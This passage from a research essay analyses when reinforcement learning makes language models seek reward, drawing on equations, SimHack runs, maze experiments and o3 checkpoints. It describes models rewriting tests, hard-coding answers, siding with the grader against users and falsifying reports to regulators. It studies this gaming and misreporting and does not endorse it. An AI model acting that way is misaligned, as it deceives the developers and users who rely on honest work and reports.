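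The explanation is that the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Each problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In a simplified case, the log-odds of the shared wrong answer against the correct one change at a rate of roughly

$$\kappa\,p_h\,(u-\bar V)$$

where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer, $\bar V$ is the network's average reward, $p_h$ is how often it gives that answer, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly a lesson from one problem carries over to others. A trick used on every problem earns $u$ on average, so training favours it only if that beats the network's usual reward. If one problem in a hundred accepts the trick and the network already succeeds on half of them, the trick loses badly. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the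 network, so that nothing could carry over, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

In another version, the remaining problems accepted only correct answers, which is closer to a mixture of broken and sound tasks. When half the problems accepted the wrong answer, carry-over between problems still held it back. The direction of the effect also depended on training step size. With very large steps, training amplified even a wrong answer that only one problem accepted, and accuracy collapsed.

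Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. In Zhang's coding tasks, each lenient test had its own flaw, and training did not increase the errors. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, rewriting the test worked every time, and hacking became dominant in several models. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the equivalent of $u$ in either case.

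For the leap-year problem, the result is reassuring only about a model learning to use the same trick everywhere. Sound tasks should discourage this, because the trick fails on them. A narrow rule or a competent reward-seeker loses nothing on sound tasks, so $u-\bar V$ doesn't describe how either fares in training.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a full-sized language model. In the largest set of runs, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models 325 times on programming tasks with loopholes and recorded when hacks made up half of all attempts. The runs varied in model size, task order, number of attempts per task and learning rate. Models reached the halfway point sooner with more attempts per task, as would be expected from the arithmetic for larger groups. But models that hacked more at the start didn't always reach it sooner, and repeated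 runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same number of tasks, with perhaps 1%, 10% and 100% of them exploitable, and then measure each copy's grader gap. Each share would need several runs because chance affects when hacking becomes frequent. For small models, the compute required need not be prohibitive. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for all their runs, or roughly 28 hours per run.

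## Does longer or more varied training favour reward-seeking?

The simplest expectation is that a small advantage adds up over training, so with a tenth of the divergence rate, the same effect takes ten times as much training. The earlier formula for the time to even odds has this property when reward-seeking has no disadvantage on ordinary tasks and there is no penalty for drifting. Under those conditions, a low divergence rate would only delay reward-seeking.

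But an advantage accumulates only while it lasts. Reward-seeking stops gaining ground once the model has another way to earn the same points.

### When another response earns the same point

Suppose that when the model isn't pursuing the score, it copies the expected value from a wrong test with probability $r$. Reward-seeking then gains a point only in the remaining share of cases, $1-r$, where the model would otherwise have written honest code. As the copying habit spreads, this share shrinks towards zero. If log-odds rise in proportion to the advantage, and reward-seeking costs nothing on ordinary tasks, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise over an endless run by a total of

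$$\int_0^\infty \eta dg\,(1-r)\,dt=\ln\frac{1}{r_0}$$

where $r_0$ is the starting value of $r$. The divergence rate, the reward gap and the length of training all drop out. If the habit starts at one attempt in 100, the limit is 4.6, which takes reward-seeking from one attempt in 1,000 to about one in 11. Rarer conflicts slow the approach to this limit without changing it. A more common habit lowers it, so if the model starts out copying in one attempt in ten, reward-seeking stops at about 1%. Under plain gradient ascent reward-seeking hardly rises at all, because the more common habit also spreads faster.

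If reward-seeking lowers the score even slightly on ordinary episodes, further training eventually reduces it. Suppose it loses 0.001 points per ordinary episode, a tenth of the break-even loss when one task in a hundred is broken. If the habit again starts at one in 100, reward-seeking increases until the model copies about 90% of wrong tests, then declines. It returns to its starting level when training has run about seven times as long as it took to reach the peak.

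The reverse can also happen. If a model already seeks reward on most wrong tests, copying out of habit earns no more reward than its usual attempt, so training has little effect on the habit. Whichever response the model learns first can therefore keep it from learning the other.

Chance also affects which response comes first. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points stayed honest throughout a run in the exact calculation. When each update used only a small sample of attempts, a few chance hacks early in the run were enough for these same starting points to sometimes lead to a more rewarding hack.

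A rule that covers most flaws still leaves some pressure towards reward-seeking. If the rule earns the point on 95% of wrong tests, reward-seeking has an advantage on the other 5%. This is equivalent to lowering the divergence rate from 1% to 0.05%, so reward-seeking takes 20 times as long to spread. The length of training matters most in this case, because such a small advantage has little effect in a short run but can add up over a long one.

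### Rare examples in very long supervised training

In supervised learning, there is a theory of what happens when training continues almost indefinitely, and in it the rarity of an example eventually stops mattering. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study a classifier that adds up weighted features of an example and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. They also assume a loss such as the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident but never reaches zero. The weights therefore keep growing, and after $t$ steps they are

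$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\ln t+\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ gives the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the growing first term eventually becomes much larger than the remainder.

The position of this boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how many copies of each there are. Each example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. A hundred copies of an example have a hundred times the effect of one, but raising the classifier's score for that example by $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ cancels this out. Since the scores keep growing, this fixed difference matters less and less.

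The process is extremely slow. Scores for the nearest examples grow roughly as $\ln t$, which is about 14 after a million steps, so a lag of 4.6 is still a third of the score. Reducing that share to a tenth would take about $e^{46}$ steps, or $10^{20}$. Soudry and colleagues prove that the boundary's distance from its final position usually shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, although the loss falls as $1/t$.

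Real networks can lose the effect of frequency much sooner. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made mistakes on one class count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on which animal the networks favoured, but most of the effect had gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings then agreed about a new picture. Networks that shared a weighting but started from different random parameters agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weighting affected the predictions no more than changing the starting parameters did. The effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal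 account of why this happens.

If motives behaved like these boundaries, conflicts in one episode in a million could eventually shape a model as much as conflicts in half of episodes, though they would take longer to do so. But the theory doesn't imply that the model's motive would change, because a network can also separate its training data by memorizing the exceptions. In the bird and hair-colour experiments described earlier, giving rare groups extra weight didn't stop large networks from relying on the shortcut, whereas discarding common examples helped a great deal. Byrd and Lipton draw a similar contrast between giving examples less weight and removing them.

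There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to reinforcement learning. The most important is that reinforcement learning may hardly strengthen behaviour that the model rarely tries, whereas supervised training pushes hardest where the model is most wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, supervised training pushes up that answer's log-odds with a strength of 0.999. For a rewarded response with the same probability, reinforcement learning by plain gradient ascent pushes with a strength of about 0.001, because the model has to try the response before training can reinforce it.

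The theory also requires many passes over the same examples, which doesn't happen when a developer keeps generating fresh programming tasks. Anything that stops the weights from growing can also preserve the effect of frequency. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large weights restored some of this effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting similarly limits how far a rare reward can shift the model, however long training lasts.

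### How many environments does reward-seeking need?

Variety might matter more than length, because each new kind of task can offer reward that the model's existing habits don't earn. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with simplified equations and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

The equations divide training into environments, each with its own kind of task. In environment $i$, the model seeks reward with probability $p_i$. When it does, its average reward is $S_i$, its reward-seeking skill. Otherwise its average reward is $L_i$, its local skill, which covers everything it can do in that environment without thinking about reward. The overall average is

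$$R_i=p_iS_i+(1-p_i)L_i$$

The propensity and both skills change during training. If they follow the gradient of the average reward, and lessons can transfer between environments, their log-odds (written "logit") change as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,p_i&=\alpha_p\sum_j C^p_{ij}\;p_j(1-p_j)(S_j-L_j)\\
\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,S_i&=\alpha_S\sum_j C^S_{ij}\;p_j\,S_j(1-S_j)\\
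\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,L_i&=\alpha_L\sum_j C^L_{ij}\;(1-p_j)\,L_j(1-L_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Each $\alpha$ is a learnability, which sets how fast its associated quantity improves. Each $C_{ij}$ is a transfer, the fraction of a lesson in environment $j$ that carries over to environment $i$. The propensity to seek reward rises where reward-seeking earns more reward than local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Both can reach full reward, so the reward gap between them eventually closes, and the outcome depends on how common reward-seeking has become by then.

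Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a lesson in one carries over to each of the others at a fraction $C$ of its strength. The whole set then behaves like a single environment in which that kind of lesson is

$$1+(N-1)\,C$$

times as effective. With 101 environments and a transfer of 0.1, the multiplier is 11. With a transfer of 0.001, it is only 1.1. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills don't, adding environments therefore speeds up reward-seeking far more than it speeds up its competitor.

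*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. In its simulations, this number rises as the starting propensity for reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. A rough calculation explains this by assuming that local skills close the gap after a fixed time, so reward-seeking has to spread before then. Under these equations, when reward-seeking is rare, the time it needs is inversely proportional to its starting propensity, and good transfer between $N$ environments divides that time by a number roughly proportional to $N$. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it therefore needs about ten times as many environments.

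The pattern also held in simulations where environments differed in their starting skills and lessons transferred better between similar ones. The simulations used three arrangements of up to 10,000 environments, with the distances between environments adjusted separately for each arrangement. They can therefore indicate how critical diversity changes, but not how many environments a real training run would need.

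These results assume that reward-seeking initially earns more than local skill on average, which may not hold when conflicts are rare. Reward-seeking may have no advantage in an environment where every test is sound. If it needs 100 environments where it has an advantage, and only one in a hundred has a flawed test, training must include about 10,000 environments. If reward-seeking does slightly worse in the sound environments, what the model learns there also transfers to others, so adding more sound environments pushes the model away from reward-seeking.

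### One kind of flaw or many

To see why variety matters, suppose that 1% of tasks in the leap-year example are still broken, but the flaws now come in $k$ unrelated kinds, such as wrong expected values, timers that the model can replace and answer files that it can read. Each narrow rule then gets training signal only from its own kind of flaw, or $d/k$ of all episodes, while a motive that transfers fully gets it from all of the broken tasks.

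If log-odds rise in proportion to the advantage and reward-seeking costs nothing, the earlier limit of $\ln(1/r_0)$ becomes

$$k\,\ln\frac{1}{r_0}$$

because the model has to learn a separate rule to close each gap. If every rule starts at one attempt in 100 and reward-seeking at one in 1,000, a single kind of flaw leaves reward-seeking at about 9% of attempts, however long training lasts. Two unrelated kinds take it to about 91%, even though the total share of broken tasks is the same. The limit is also the same if the second kind appears only after the model has mastered the first. A model that looks settled at 9% could therefore change its motive after the developers add one new type of task.

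Plain gradient ascent requires much more variety. The table compares how long reward-seeking and a single narrow rule, each starting at one attempt in 100, would take to reach even odds if neither affected the other. Reward-seeking gets there first when the number of kinds exceeds the value shown.

| Starting propensity of reward-seeking | Log-odds rise with advantage | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
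| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 kinds | 9.4 kinds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 kinds | 93 kinds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 kinds | 925 kinds |

In the right-hand column, which follows the scaling in *Physics of RL*, a motive that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as much variety. In the middle column, it needs only half a kind more. A training method that boosts rare successes, as GRPO does, should fall between the two, so working out critical diversity requires knowing the training method as well as the list of tasks.

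Weak transfer raises these numbers further. If only a tenth of what a model learns about reward-seeking from one kind of flaw carries over to another, a model that starts at one in 1,000 needs about 85 kinds under plain gradient ascent instead of ten. Variety also doesn't reduce what reward-seeking loses on ordinary episodes. If that loss is more than about a hundredth of a point per episode, training disfavours reward-seeking on average, whether the broken tasks contain one kind of flaw or a thousand.

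To find $k$, a developer would have to count the rules a model would need to exploit the bugs, rather than the bugs themselves. Wrong expected values, overly lenient tests and tests that check only a few examples look like three kinds of flaw, but a model could exploit all of them with the single rule of satisfying the visible tests.

### Objections to the argument from variety

One of several objections readers raised to *Physics of RL* is that a skill can transfer well across environments without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic probably does, as do many of the reasoning skills that developers hope to produce, and varied training should strengthen all of them. In the equations, these would count as local skills with high transfer, and they would close the gap sooner. A general habit of reading specifications carefully could therefore benefit from variety as much as reward-seeking does.

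Another reader liked the idea of learnability but was unsure whether it favours reward-seeking or drives specific to one context. Reasoning explicitly about reward might lead a model to discover good strategies and apply them elsewhere. But a context-specific drive might bring the best strategy to mind more easily. For example, a model with a strong interest in fast programs may find a clever optimisation sooner than one that starts by asking what the grader measures.

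The reader mentioned earlier, who asked for an explicit cost, thought that if reward-seeking can replace many expensive skills, it should win however rare it is at the start. The equations also leave out the possibility that reward-seeking depends on those skills. For example, a reward-seeker writing a sorting function uses the same programming knowledge as any other model, but in the equations, improving a local skill has no effect on reward-seeking skill. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic and notes that including the effect would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

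Another objection concerns what the equations count as reward-seeking. In the comments, the essay's author contrasted actions that happen to lead to high reward with actions that follow from thinking about the grading process. One commenter objected that this conflates whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the scoring process as something it can influence. For example, an AI rewarded for improving a user's heart rate, sleep and step count might plan carefully to force the user to exercise, without considering tampering with its reward. Another AI might tamper with its reward without planning to, then do it again because training reinforced it. A single propensity can't represent all these combinations, and each might transfer differently to new tasks.

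Critical diversity remains a hypothesis until someone tests the equations on language models, as the essay suggests. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward some of the time, build environments where that reasoning helps, and train on increasingly large subsets of them. They could then measure how well each skill transfers and check whether a model that starts out reasoning about reward less often needs more environments.

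### What happened in longer runs

The cleanest experiment on training length comes from the maze games. In Cheese on a Dish, agents given 200 million steps of ordinary training learned to pursue the cheese only when it was apart from the dish in at least about 1% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended this training to 1,500 million steps, with three runs for each setting. When the cheese and dish were apart in only 0.1% of levels, the agents gradually learned to go to the cheese rather than the dish. The extra training helped less as this share fell further. Even after 1,500 million steps, ordinary training did worse than most methods that seek out high-regret levels did within 200 million.

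Longer training helped roughly as much as would be expected if its effect simply accumulated, although the researchers describe the benefit as slight. If the threshold falls in proportion to the length of training, 7.5 times as many steps should lower it from 1% to about 0.13%. At a share of 0.01%, the agents would need about 20,000 million steps, far more than they received. The poor results at lower shares are therefore compatible with training that steadily favours reward-seeking but was too short to produce it. The experiment can't show whether this effect would continue or fade with more training.

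For language models, the *SimHack* experiments show that much depends on factors other than training length. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one version, the model could pass by writing its own test function and making it too easy. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. A higher initial hacking rate did not reliably lead to earlier onset, defined as the step at which hacks first make up half of all attempts.

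They built a simulator to predict the onset. It tracks the probabilities of solving each problem correctly, hacking it and doing anything else. At each step, it draws some attempts and adjusts the probabilities, letting the result on one problem affect the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much.

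The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising orders in which to present the same problems, with the same loopholes. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four obvious ones: random, easiest first, most hackable first and least hackable first. Until then, the models trained on the chosen orders also solved slightly more problems honestly. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the starting model and the number of exploitable tasks.

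Starting with easy problems, a common choice in training, led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in the run, when the model has few correct solutions to compete with its hacks. This fits the earlier formula $dg=qf(1-h)$, in which the pressure to exploit a task grows as honest success becomes less likely. But *Physics of RL* reports that changing the order of environments made little qualitative difference to its equations, so they may omit something that affects when hacking takes hold.

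The simulator also showed that hacks differ in how far their influence spreads. In the version with visible examples, the problems with the greatest influence on others were those that drew out blatant shortcuts, rather than those where the model most often passed with incorrect code. In the top-ranked problem, the model had to count the ways to colour a grid, and it returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. A few conspicuous conflicts may therefore account for most of the influence, which a single divergence rate would not reflect because it counts every conflict equally.

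However, all of the problems in these experiments were exploitable, and the researchers measured hacking rather than motives. A later onset gives a developer more time to stop training before hacking spreads, but the loopholes would still be there if training continued.

Most of the evidence on motives in a long training run comes from o3. Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of the model from successive stages of its reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each version 36 times to give it different beliefs about who preferred which coding style. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law. The increase was strong on short Python problems and on tasks where the model had made a promise, but weaker and less consistent on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included a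 moral dilemma.

The researchers considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to remember them. Neither explained the change. The rise also extended beyond coding style. In a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators, beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version but a large effect on the late one. But this was a single run, and the researchers didn't vary its length and its mix of tasks separately. The model also became more capable during training, so the comparison can't show whether extra episodes, new kinds of task or greater ability caused the change.

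The kind of training seems to matter. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested many models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score, five of them unrelated to coding. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited the scoring, while a larger reasoning budget increased it only slightly.

Safety training may not permanently stop the rise in reasoning about reward. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the researchers who studied o3, who observed that this reasoning increased again when they gave further capabilities training to models that had already been through safety training. They had not examined this in depth, but it gives developers a reason to repeat tests of a model's motives after each further round of reinforcement learning.
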